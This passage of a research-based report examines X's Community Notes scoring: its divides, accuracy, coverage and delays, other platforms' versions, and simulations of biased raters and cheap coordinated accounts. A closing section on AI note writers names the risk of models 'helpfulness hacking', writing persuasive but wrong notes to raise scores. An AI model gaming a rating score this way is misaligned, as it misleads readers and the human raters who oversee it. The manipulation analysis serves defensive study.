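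This argument is convincing for claims that have a clear answer and that raters check. It is weaker where both camps share a mistaken belief, because the formula can't detect the error. ICIP describes a different problem in consultations, where ranking by common ground can reward vague statements because few people object to them. Notes may be less prone to this, since they respond to a specific post and raters can reject uninformative ones.

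A low score doesn't mean that a note is wrong either. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by topic and found that X had published 27.2% of those about scams and fraud, but only 6.7% of those about immigration. People may write worse notes about immigration, but disagreement between the camps on the topic would produce the same gap. The Community Notes team accepts that some correct notes won't be shown. In the interview, Keith Coleman, who leads the product, asked whether there was any point in showing a correct note that wouldn't inform people, and said that a note people consider unfair may reduce trust in the whole system.

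### Why there is only one divide

The main divide the software finds in the ratings resembles the left-right political split. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, compared the positions with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that they lined up. The match is imperfect, and Bertani and colleagues warn against reading the positions as direct measures of political ideology.

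Wojcik and colleagues gave raters one position because they had little data. After filtering, they had about 124,000 ratings, with a median of 10 per note. A second position for each rater and note reduced the prediction error by only about 4%, and it made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. The researchers expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew, but every model in X's system still uses one position.

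Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one position for each rater and note is still enough. They refitted the core formula with two positions to 212.9 million ratings from X's public data. On a later release with 55.7 million ratings, they hid 2% of the ratings and predicted them. The second position reduced the prediction error by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. The gain from the second is not much bigger than in 2022, but it is much less likely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the extra positions gave no improvement.

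They interpret the second divide as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine were the most extreme on it. To check that the divide was more than a quirk of those topics, they removed both from the data and estimated the raters' positions from the other eight topics. These positions still helped predict how people rated notes on COVID and Ukraine, and the second position helped more than the first. This is good evidence of a second lasting difference between raters, but weaker evidence that the difference is trust in institutions, because the second divide in this test only loosely matched the one in the full data.

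In the worked example, a note could also split people along the second divide. If half of the raters in each political camp trust health agencies, and only they approve a note that cites one, each camp's approval is 50%. The line is then flat at 0.50 and the helpfulness score is 0.30, the same as for Note A, which divided people by politics. The model rates the note as mediocre and politically neutral, and the note's score does not show that the raters who liked it in both camps were the ones who trust health agencies.

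The real data show the same pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second position to the model would not get the most divisive notes published under the present rule, because their helpfulness scores are low in both versions. X would have to decide whether bridging means agreement across both divides or across either one. Requiring both would mean fewer notes pass than now, while accepting either would let more through, including some that people reject because they distrust the sources.

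## What Community Notes has achieved in use

Researchers have measured how accurate X's notes are, how much they slow a post's spread, how many misleading posts get one and how quickly. Most of the evidence comes from the period before September 2025, when people still wrote all the notes.

### Accuracy

In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Allen and colleagues, medical professionals checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, report this figure in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). The result is good, but it covers only one topic, and perhaps an easy one. Vaccines have a large scientific literature that writers can cite, while a note on breaking news may have to rely on the first few reports.

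A newer check covers every topic, but it measures what raters think of the notes. People normally rate a note because their feed showed them the post, so many already have a view on the subject. To get more neutral opinions, Community Notes sometimes asks people to rate notes picked at random. Laprevotte used these ratings to grade notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. For the notes X showed, some of which AI programs had written, 91% of the ratings that were either Helpful or Not Helpful were Helpful.

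Contributors also depend on professional fact-checkers for some of their accuracy. Fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes cite most, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, as Meta has in the United States, contributors may have less to cite.

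### Effect on a post's spread

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts fall by 46% after X attaches a note. Chuai and colleagues (2024) estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average, and found that a note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post. Both teams studied the live site, so they had to estimate how far each post would have spread without a note. Twitter's live experiment in 2022, described earlier, also supports a real effect.

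However, a note can only affect engagement that comes after it appears. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If 80% of reposts have already happened, cutting the rest by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total. If the note appeared after half the reposts, the same cut would prevent 23%. Chuai and colleagues studied X's staged rollout of the program and found only limited reductions in total engagement with misinformation, which fits this arithmetic.

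Notes may also work less well on posts by influential accounts. The Oversight Board cites a study in which users agreed less about such posts and were more likely to see the notes on them as incorrect. This makes X less likely to show a note on the posts that reach the most people. It is less clear whether the notes that do appear on these posts have a weaker effect.

### Coverage

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 reached Helpful status and 87.7% stayed at Needs More Ratings. Raters found the other 4% or so unhelpful. These figures count notes, and a post can have several notes, so they don't show how many posts went uncorrected. Researchers have estimated that number in several ways.

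| Posts counted | Share with a shown note |
|---|---|
| Posts with at least one proposed note, 2021 to January 2025 | 13.6% |
| Misleading posts with an accurate proposed note | 26% |
| Posts on X that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 | 20.5% |
| Posts by five accounts that pushed false claims, at the height of the 2024 Southport riots in the UK | 0.1% (1 of 1,060) |

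The 26% comes from a study that Truong and colleagues cite. The study covered only misleading posts on which someone had proposed an accurate note, and it found that X never showed the accurate notes on 74% of them. Coverage of all misleading posts must therefore be lower than 26%. The Southport figure counts everything the five accounts posted, some of which may have needed no correction. The AFP figure, from Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking*, is useful because people outside X chose which posts to check, though a news agency may pick different claims from the ones users care about.

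A note can stay at Needs More Ratings because few people rated it or because the raters disagreed. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice to pass. But even among human-written notes with enough ratings, they found that only 10.4% reached Helpful status and 9.0% reached Not Helpful, while about 80% remained undecided.

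### Delay

Truong and colleagues give an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its note. The Oversight Board also cites a study that puts the average at 65.7 hours, and LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, gives 14 days. The studies cover different sets of notes, and a few late ones can raise an average sharply. If 99 notes appeared after ten hours and one after 1,000 hours, the average would be nearly 20 hours. The median would be a better guide to the typical delay.

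X's software causes little of the delay. Laprevotte estimates that ratings take about 20 minutes to reach the scoring program, and that X holds a passing note for another 30 to 60 minutes before showing it. Nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for someone to write the note and for enough people to rate it. The study behind the 65.7-hour figure also found that the longer this takes, the less likely raters are to agree.

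Professional fact-checkers can be even slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check appeared four days after a false story first circulated, according to a study that Laprevotte cites. The comparison is rough because this delay is measured from when the story first circulated, while the delay for notes is measured from when each post appeared.

### The Los Angeles ballot count

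Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. As officials updated the count the next night, the Associated Press's automated feed briefly showed about 24,000 new votes for one group of candidates and none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger. PolitiFact quotes the agency's explanation that the feed picked up a second group of candidates, including Pratt, exactly one minute later. Together, the two updates gave Pratt 21,870 votes and the incumbent, Karen Bass, 12,850. But someone had taken a screenshot during that minute, and posts on X presented it as proof of a rigged election.

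*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and together had about 25 million views. Of these notes, 51 correctly said the claim was false, citing evidence such as the county's official results. A federal prosecutor from the Trump administration had also checked the county's records and called the claim false. X showed none of the 60 notes.

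The notes had plenty of ratings. A public dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones put nearly all of them in the deadlocked group. The formula explains why more ratings would not have helped. Suppose two camps have positions of +0.5 and −0.5, as in the earlier example. The note's position is then the difference between the camps' approval rates, and X requires it to be below 0.5. Even if everyone in one camp approves a note, the other camp can block it when at least half of its raters reject it, no matter how many raters the first camp has.

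DiResta calls this a veto on basic fact-checking. She chose the case because the corrections failed, so it doesn't show how often corrections fail. The ratings also don't include each rater's reasons, and some people may have disliked a note's wording or sources. That is unlikely to explain why all 51 notes failed, since many people and several AI programs wrote them. DiResta also considers whether the raters were mostly people whose feeds had shown them the rumour and who leaned towards believing it, but she doubts this because the posts had reached millions of people.

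Wider data suggest a similar pattern. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study of a year of X's data, found that the features that make the system credible also limit its effect on polarising topics. Citing the researchers' submission, the Oversight Board reports that about half of the notes were on "soft news", such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. X also publishes a much smaller share of notes on immigration than on scams, which fits this pattern.

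### Whether restraint is the price of trust

The Oversight Board sets out much the same defence of low coverage as the Community Notes team, that a high bar protects the notes' quality and legitimacy. A reader who distrusts fact-checkers may accept a correction that people from their own side have approved. In Los Angeles, the rule that blocked 51 accurate notes also blocked eight that argued the rumour was true. Under a majority vote, either kind of note could have appeared, depending on which side had more raters.

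There is some evidence that people trust notes. Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that users trusted them more than flags that marked a post as misleading without explaining why. DiResta supports Community Notes and accepts that requiring consensus adds legitimacy, but she argues in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that even well-supported corrections often fail to appear on intensely partisan subjects. People who saw the Los Angeles posts but weren't in the program would have had no sign that dozens of people had submitted corrections.

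The defence assumes that showing more notes would reduce trust, but how much probably depends on which notes X added. Notes that most people in both camps like but few have rated would probably lower trust only a little. The effect of accurate notes that one camp rejects is harder to predict, because that camp might come to distrust Community Notes as it already distrusts professional fact-checkers.

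### Versions on other platforms

Meta built its system from X's published algorithm and began showing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States in April 2025, when it ended its fact-checking program there. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes* (2026), a person's ratings start to count after they have submitted ten, and nobody can change a rating later. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, whereas a "false" label from a fact-checker could. Meta told the Oversight Board that it has no plans to allow AI note writers, although people may use AI to help them write.

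In September 2025, Meta said that 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes and that it had published about 6% of them (roughly 900). A year later, it reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July 2026. It is unclear whether the 50,000 includes unpublished notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) takes them all as published, but *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026), an AFP report, says only that contributors "produced" them. If the figure counts all notes written and Meta still published 6%, it would have published about 3,000.

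Mündges contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that Meta labelled under its fact-checking program in the European Union in 2025. Mündges attributes the gap to the need for a separate note on every copy of a post, while software can apply a fact-check label to all the copies it finds. Under Meta's rules, however, when the software finds nearly identical posts in the same app, contributors decide whether to add the note to them as well. The comparison is therefore uneven, because one note can cover several posts, but the copies still have to wait for raters.

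Meta says that notes now appear on twice as many US posts a day as fact-check labels did. Indicator found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked carried a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. Both can be true if Meta's contributors mostly correct claims that professional fact-checkers don't cover. The fact-checked posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York.

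Outsiders can't check much of this because Meta has not released downloadable data as X does. Meta's public page, *Helpful Community Notes*, lists around 50 notes from the past 24 hours. In September 2026, Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries without showing any notes to the public. In its *Statement on Meta's Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the Oversight Board again asked for performance data from the United States before any expansion. The board was also still waiting for Meta's first report on how the company would choose countries.

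TikTok's version, Footnotes, opened to users in the United States in July 2025 with nearly 80,000 contributors, according to Presser (2025), the company's head of operations. It supplements TikTok's fact-checkers and doesn't affect a video's ranking. Notes can cite other TikTok videos as sources. The Express Tribune reports that TikTok uses its own bridging algorithm, but Truong and colleagues write that it adopted X's. Indicator reviewed 100 proposed footnotes around the time of the launch and doubted that the feature would be a great success. It's hard to tell from the contributor count how many videos Footnotes has corrected, and Truong and colleagues noted that outsiders had no access to TikTok's data or algorithm. YouTube began piloting a similar feature in June 2024, according to ISD, the research institute behind *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*.

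### People judging what people wrote

Even before AI writers arrived, contributors wrote far more notes than raters could settle. The share of notes that reached Helpful status peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. X had made its thresholds stricter over the years, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that notes got worse or that raters became more divided.

Writers were also leaving sooner. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. People whose first note reached Helpful status were much more likely to write again. Having a note published may encourage people to continue, though those who write good notes may also already be more committed.

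Contributors were also partisan, tending to write notes on posts by the other side and to rate notes from their own side as helpful, according to studies cited by the Oversight Board. The accuracy of the vaccine notes suggests that a system can get reliable results from partisan raters if it requires agreement between them, but it then shows no note where they can't agree. Adding writers can't solve that problem, although AI writers have helped raise the number of notes that reach Helpful status each day by 86% since September 2025, according to Miller and colleagues.

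### Publishing by precedent

Some proposed remedies would change who writes or approves notes. European fact-checkers suggested to the Oversight Board that platforms could approve certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their ratings more weight. De and colleagues (2024) proposed Supernotes, in which a language model combines the notes people have written on a post into one that more raters might accept. Later notifications help with delay, and Meta sends them to some users who reposted or commented on a post before it got a note.

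Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal, which compares new notes with ones X has already published, instead changes how the system uses its ratings. The current score is partly a test of popularity. X's software scales the penalty on large helpfulness scores by the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60. In effect, each note starts with about nine imaginary ratings that give it no support:

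helpfulness score = average unexplained approval × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and unexplained approval is the part that a rater's leniency and viewpoint don't predict. A note with ten ratings needs an average unexplained approval of about 0.76 to score 0.40, which is close to unanimous praise. With 50 ratings it needs 0.47, and with 100 it needs 0.44. The current scaling matters much more than the small penalty in the earlier worked example. It would lower Note B's score, which rests on ten ratings, from 0.425 to about 0.22, and X would not show the note.

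Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met every other condition in the core model but fell short of the required 0.40. About a third of them already had an average above 0.40 and needed only more ratings of the same kind. But among those at least 180 days old, 44% got no ratings that counted after their first day.

The proposal reuses two things X already has, its estimates of each rater's leniency and viewpoint and its record of past decisions. It ignores the note's own helpfulness score and position. For each of the two camps, it adds up four things: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong viewpoints. A new note must do at least as well on all eight totals as each of at least five published notes, and it must also meet three other conditions:

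- No note that X has rated Not Helpful does at least as well as the new one on all eight.
- It has support worth about eight typical ratings.
- It would still pass after one more rating of the strongest possible opposition from either camp.

Laprevotte proves that the rule satisfies several axioms, including the earlier guarantee about favourable ratings. The rule also can't reject a note that does at least as well on all eight totals as one it accepts. Adding a published note to the record can only make it easier for other notes to pass, and adding a rejected note can only make it harder. These properties make decisions consistent with X's earlier ones but don't ensure that the notes are true. If X had published bad notes on weak evidence, the rule would accept similar evidence again.

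Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public data for 857,256 notes in the order the ratings arrived. X had published 91,670 of them, and the rule accepted 105,019, including 75% of those X published. Publishing every note that either method accepted would have added 35,945 notes, raising the share published from 10.7% to 14.9%. For notes that both methods published, the rule was typically 0.9 hours faster, a small gain compared with an average delay of 26 hours.

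Among ratings of randomly picked notes, 85.8% were Helpful for the added notes, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published. About a third of the added notes would no longer pass when X finalizes a note's status, two weeks after it is written. Rechecking the notes until then would leave 22,351 additions, with 91.0% Helpful ratings. X already uses a newer scoring model for notes with fewer ratings, and a looser version of it did slightly better. The notes that only this version added scored about two points higher than those that only the precedent rule added, so X might get much of the benefit by adjusting its own software.

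A replay also can't show how people would have rated the notes if they had appeared earlier. The rule would probably not have published the Los Angeles notes either, because it still requires support from both camps and penalizes notes that one camp heavily opposes.

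## Tests of how bridging withstands biased and coordinated raters

X's records show which notes the system published, but not which deserved it or which raters acted in bad faith. To find out how often bridging goes wrong, researchers have run X's published code on invented ratings, or on real ratings with some added or removed. The tests cover attempts to get bad notes shown and attempts to keep good ones hidden.

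### Errors with honest raters

Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They gave every note a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint position, and every rater a true leniency and position. From these they generated about 1.8 million ratings, with some randomness, matching the number of ratings per note and per rater to X's data. The scoring code then estimated the true values from the ratings alone. The researchers counted a note as worth showing if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its true position was between −0.5 and +0.5, the same limits that X applies to its estimates.

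They measured four error rates. In the table's example, 200 of 1,000 notes deserve to be shown, and the algorithm publishes 120 of those and 40 others.

| Error rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay unpublished | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 40 of 160 (25%) |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 40 of 800 (5%) |
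| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 80 of 840 (10%) |

Infiltration and waste are low in the example because most notes don't deserve to be shown. They rarely passed 20% in the simulations either, so anyone who looked only at these two rates would think the algorithm is accurate.

Suppression was above 40% in every condition the researchers tested, even though all raters were honest. It passed 80% when raters differed widely in leniency, and pollution came close to 80% when notes were strongly partisan. The paper's discussion gives a lower range, 30–40%, for both rates when neither raters nor notes are polarised and raters don't favour notes from their own side.

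A shortage of ratings probably explains much of this. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes in a smaller test, suppression fell to 1.3% and pollution to 7%. The notes in that test also varied less in quality, so the extra ratings may not explain all of the improvement.

The 40% figure depends on assumptions that X's data hardly constrain. The researchers chose settings that reproduced the real mix of Helpful and Not Helpful ratings. They tried ten million combinations of settings and found that this mix roughly fixes the average helpfulness and the amount of randomness, but barely constrains how much notes differ in quality or how partisan raters are, and the error rates depend heavily on both. Under the default settings, about 38% of notes have a true helpfulness above 0.40, whereas X publishes about 8% of real notes. If fewer real notes deserve to be shown, X is losing fewer good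 ones than the simulation implies.

With no bad raters or polarisation, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published, which suggests that most of the "unhelpful" notes that got through were close to the cut-off. The simulation doesn't measure accuracy, so its pollution rate doesn't conflict with the finding that 97% of published vaccine notes were accurate.

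### Raters who misrate on purpose

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who judged unhelpful notes honestly but usually marked helpful ones Not Helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, suppression and pollution both reached 100%, meaning that every helpful note stayed hidden and every published note was unhelpful. When the bad raters misrated helpful notes only about 70% of the time, the same collapse occurred once they made up more than 20% of all raters.

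The researchers blame the filter that removes people whose ratings too often disagree with the outcome. Once bad raters exceed 12%, they shift the outcomes, so the filter no longer catches them. But turning the filter off changed the results little, so its failure can't be the whole explanation. The software may also treat the split between honest and bad raters as a difference of viewpoint, which would make good notes look one-sided, but the researchers didn't test this.

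In another version, the bad raters misrated only helpful notes with one particular slant. Having about 20% of raters do this was enough to cut the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published from around 20% to around 1%, while other notes were unaffected. When raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of them could suppress nine in ten targeted notes. Most of the raters the filter removed in the coordinated tests were honest.

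Recruiting bad raters on this scale would be hard, because X's data at the time contained about 1.15 million raters, and 12% of them would be about 138,000 accounts. But the simulation picked bad raters at random, so they were no more active than anyone else. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings. A much smaller group of very active raters could therefore supply 12% of the ratings.

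Nudo and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the most active raters by deleting those raters' ratings and running X's code again. The number of notes shown fell by 4,587, or 3%, from 152,565. The number of raters removed is given as 10 in the paper's text but 100 in its chart. The overlap between the two sets of notes implies that about 5,800 notes were no longer shown and about 1,200 new ones qualified.

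The most active tenth of raters were also more partisan than the rest and leaned Republican. This doesn't show that they manipulated anything. Deleting any large block of ratings would change some results, and the researchers didn't compare their deletions with random deletions of the same size. They also understate the size of the groups they removed, describing 10,000 of the 1.3 million raters as about 0.007% of the total when it is about 0.8%.

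### Adding a few ratings to real notes

Someone trying to manipulate a single note doesn't need to control a large share of all raters. In *Gaming Consensus*, a joint study by Stanford and X's Community Notes team, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) asked how many added ratings would push a real note over the 0.40 threshold. They used X's public data from January 2025 and considered only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The added ratings came from simulated accounts that the software classified as holding a range of viewpoints, so their approval looked like agreement between opponents. The researchers call this synthetic consensus.

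The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten ratings would lift over the threshold. One figure is for accounts within the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached, and the other is for accounts spread over the wider range found among real raters.

| Notes with a helpfulness score | Range reached in simulation | Full range of real raters |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
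| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure is 10.7%, but 7.0% is closer to what the researchers showed an operator could do. The notes that were easy to lift were mostly middling. Almost none of the lowest quarter would have passed, and none of the notes that raters had clearly rejected. Laprevotte found that many notes just below 0.40 may be good ones that few people have rated, so lifting them would do little harm. Lifting misleading notes that have drawn only mild disapproval is more dangerous.

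Selvam and colleagues tested only the core formula, not the live site with the other safeguards X runs on top of it, so the real number of ratings needed may be higher. They also assumed that nobody else rates the note afterwards. On X, a note that becomes visible draws more ratings, which can take its status away again, though people would see the note until then. However, the researchers added ratings one at a time, and a better search might have needed fewer.

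A handful of hostile ratings could also push many published notes below the threshold. X makes this slightly harder by sometimes letting a published note keep its status until its score falls below 0.39. A wrongly hidden note is less likely to be corrected than a wrongly published one, because fewer people see it.

### The price of an account

Selvam and colleagues estimate that lifting one note costs about $30. Ten accounts cost $3 each for a month, and ten ratings cost about five cents each, assuming each takes ten seconds and the rater earns California's minimum wage. Analysing the public data costs almost nothing. Because the accounts make up $30 of the $30.50 total, using agents to cast the ratings would save only about 50 cents.

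The estimate leaves out the work of building a rating history for each account, which agents could greatly reduce. It also counts only one month of phone service, although X requires accounts to be at least six months old. If an operator had to pay for all six months, the ten accounts would cost $180. An operator who reused the accounts for other notes without X noticing would pay less per note.

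The $3 is the retail price of a cheap American prepaid phone plan, which an operator would need because X requires contributors to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. No one is known to have bought a working contributor account at that price. Numbers bought in bulk might cost less, and numbers from carriers that X doesn't trust might be cheaper but useless for verification. The $30 is therefore a rough estimate, and the finding that accounts cost far more than ratings is more reliable.

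How long accounts survive matters as much as their price. Alliance4Europe's *Hungarian elections report CIB Network* (2026) describes a network of coordinated X accounts that investigators had exposed before the Dutch elections. X began suspending some of them in the following weeks, but most were still active when the investigators checked again. These accounts were not known to be Community Notes contributors, whom X may watch more closely, but the case suggests that an operator would not necessarily lose every account after a campaign was exposed.

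### What the safeguards cost

Phone verification sets a minimum price for each account. X could raise that price by requiring older accounts or accepting fewer carriers, but this would also exclude honest people, especially newcomers and people whose carriers X doesn't accept. CAPTCHAs would slow down each rating, which would also delay honest notes.

X also requires a published note to have at least four Helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero, and sometimes more. A large crowd from one camp therefore can't get a note published alone, but an operator with accounts in both camps needs only slightly more ratings than it would without this rule. A good note also has to wait until enough people from the less active camp have rated it.

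Another check looks for correlated raters, accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. X can drop their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change. Selvam and colleagues think this is the existing safeguard best suited to synthetic consensus, because accounts that an operator reuses leave a visible pattern. It is less useful against a group that acts once. It may also flag honest raters, since Nudo and colleagues found that ordinary raters return to notes on the same authors' posts far more than chance would predict.

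X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score drops too far, the note must gather more ratings before X shows it. This limits how much an operator can do with a few busy accounts. When Nudo and colleagues deleted the ratings of the 1,000 most active people, about as many as X leaves out, 5% fewer notes qualified. X's check is milder because it delays such notes instead of rejecting them, but the delay comes when speed matters most.

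Other changes to the formula would also make manipulation harder. Raising the 0.40 threshold would force an operator to produce more false ratings, but it would also hide more good notes. The formula could also use more than one viewpoint position, which would force an operator to imitate more kinds of disagreement. Selvam and colleagues worry that the formula would then reward agreement across differences that don't matter, such as taste in humour. This is less of a concern if the second divide is trust in institutions, as Andreou and Sirivianos believe.

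### Choosing the raters at random

As a result of this work, X added a defence that stops an operator from choosing which notes to rate. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications or a special feed, and recalculates each note's score from these ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note.

Selvam and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sample of 1%. An operator who needs ten ratings can normally get them from ten accounts. If X asks a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, the operator needs about 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample on average, which raises the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. The researchers don't report what share of contributors X actually asks.

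This sampling has little effect on honest contributors, because they can still rate whatever they like. Its weakness is that many people ignore such requests. Suppose X asks 13,000 people, which is 1% of 1.3 million, and only one in a hundred answers, giving about 130 honest ratings. An operator with 1,000 accounts would have about ten in the sample and would answer from all of them, supplying about 7% of the ratings with less than 0.1% of the accounts. The check is also of little use for a note until enough solicited ratings have arrived, and waiting for them slows the system.

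The researchers calculated the hundredfold increase from their cost model and did not test the new check against their simulated accounts. Four of the seven work on Community Notes at X, and a fifth was an intern there. That gave them the access to deploy a defence, but an outside test of it would be more convincing.

Most of these safeguards are extra conditions that a note must meet before X shows it. They make it harder to publish a bad note but do little to protect a good note from hostile raters, and some give those raters another way to block it. Correlated-rater detection is the main exception, because X can discard a group's hostile ratings as well as its favourable ones.

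### A campaign to remove notes

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts tried to remove notes from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets unhelpful and posted their own notes, sometimes identically worded, saying that no correction was needed. Two of the five accounts were active almost only during the election.

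Notes on these tweets lost their Helpful status more often than usual. Indicator takes this as a sign that even a small group can be fairly effective, though the accounts didn't succeed every time. The evidence that the accounts caused the losses is weaker than the evidence that they worked together. Notes on a prime minister's tweets attract many partisan raters during an election, and some of these notes would probably have lost their status anyway. Some of the group's objections were also correct. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and neither the parties nor X replied to its questions.

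The campaign was crude, and correlated-rater detection should readily detect accounts that repeat the same text and ratings. It is unclear whether X noticed. A more careful group would be harder to find, so one documented case is weak evidence of how common manipulation is.

### Open code and open data

X publishes both its scoring code and its ratings, which helps people who want to manipulate notes. Selvam and colleagues say that X can't make this data much harder to analyze without giving up its commitment to openness. X releases the ratings after a 48-hour delay, which keeps manipulators from using them to follow a new note's score and does little to hinder outside researchers.

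Openness also made all of these tests possible. One group that submitted a comment to the Oversight Board (2025) says it could do its analysis only because X publishes its data. An investigation like Indicator's also requires data on how each account rated.

The findings may not apply to Meta's system, which has changed since its launch. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) says the company now measures helpfulness and consensus separately and combines them into one score. Outsiders can't test whether this score is harder or easier to manipulate than X's formula. A manipulator could still learn something by submitting ratings and watching which notes appear. Secrecy therefore gives Meta only some protection, and it also keeps out most of the people who would report a flaw.

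### Bridging compared with a plain vote

Bridging's clearest advantage over a plain vote is that it resists a crowd from one side. In the earlier worked example, all eight raters in the larger camp approved Note A and both raters in the smaller camp rejected it. Under Birdwatch's original 84% rule, three more favourable accounts from either camp would have got the note published. Under bridging, a hundred more from the larger camp would raise its approval to 98% but leave its helpfulness score at 0.30.

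The advantage is much smaller if the software places the new accounts in the smaller camp. In the simplified example, three such accounts would again be enough, and X's penalty on notes with few ratings would raise this to about five. Bridging therefore makes an operator's accounts harder to prepare but doesn't necessarily require many more of them, as one would expect from the copying argument in the theory of rankings. Sampling raises the number greatly, and a platform could also use it with a plain vote.

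Bridging can be worse than a majority vote at protecting good notes. If 12% of raters always reject a note and 70% of the others approve it, it would win a majority vote with about 62% approval. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, the same share of bad raters hid every helpful note. Part of the difference comes from the high approval threshold rather than from bridging itself. Under the 84% rule, a note facing the same hostile raters would need approval from more than 95% of everyone else. But a majority vote would also publish notes that only the larger camp likes, and neither study ran one on its ratings to compare the total number of errors.

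## AI note writers working under human raters

The attacks described so far add false ratings to notes that already exist. An operator could instead write notes that real raters will approve. X has invited people to try this since September 2025, when it first let AI programs propose Community Notes. Human contributors still rate the notes, and their ratings determine which ones X shows. A year later, AI programs were writing more than half of all shown notes. The programme is the best live test so far of machines optimising for a bridging score, because the raters are real and X publishes their ratings.

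### The plan and its risks

Li, De and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for AI note writers in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, at about the time X announced it. They argued that people trust notes because of who rates them, so language models could write notes without weakening that trust. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

Another proposal is to train the models on raters' decisions. One model would learn to predict how people with various viewpoints would rate a draft. The software would convert those predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and the writing model would be trained to produce drafts that score higher.

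A test of *Supernotes* (2024), the merged notes mentioned earlier, had already suggested that a model could write notes with broad appeal. Participants rated them more helpful than the best existing notes, and X's algorithm also scored them higher, a sign that they appealed to people who usually disagree. However, the study recruited its raters, who may have read more patiently than people scrolling through X.

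Li and colleagues named four risks. A model trained to raise its score might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Human writers might lose interest once machines do most of the work. Notes might converge on the same bland, inoffensive style. And there might be too many notes for people to rate.

### Admission checks and quotas

An AI writer is an account that proposes notes through X's programming interface. Before other contributors can rate its notes, it has to pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent trial notes:

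- At least 95% must have links that open.
- At least 98% must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A small model called ClaimOpinion scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the bottom fifth of shown notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts had started this process by June 2026. Of the 52 that submitted 50 notes, five failed, all because of ClaimOpinion. Another 15 passed but never published. That left 32 active writers, 19 of whom were still writing. None of the checks tests whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it.

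The daily quota filters writers more strictly. It depends on the hit rate, which is the number of notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by the number of counted notes. X usually counts notes from the last 14 days and leaves out those with both no verdict and fewer than ten ratings.

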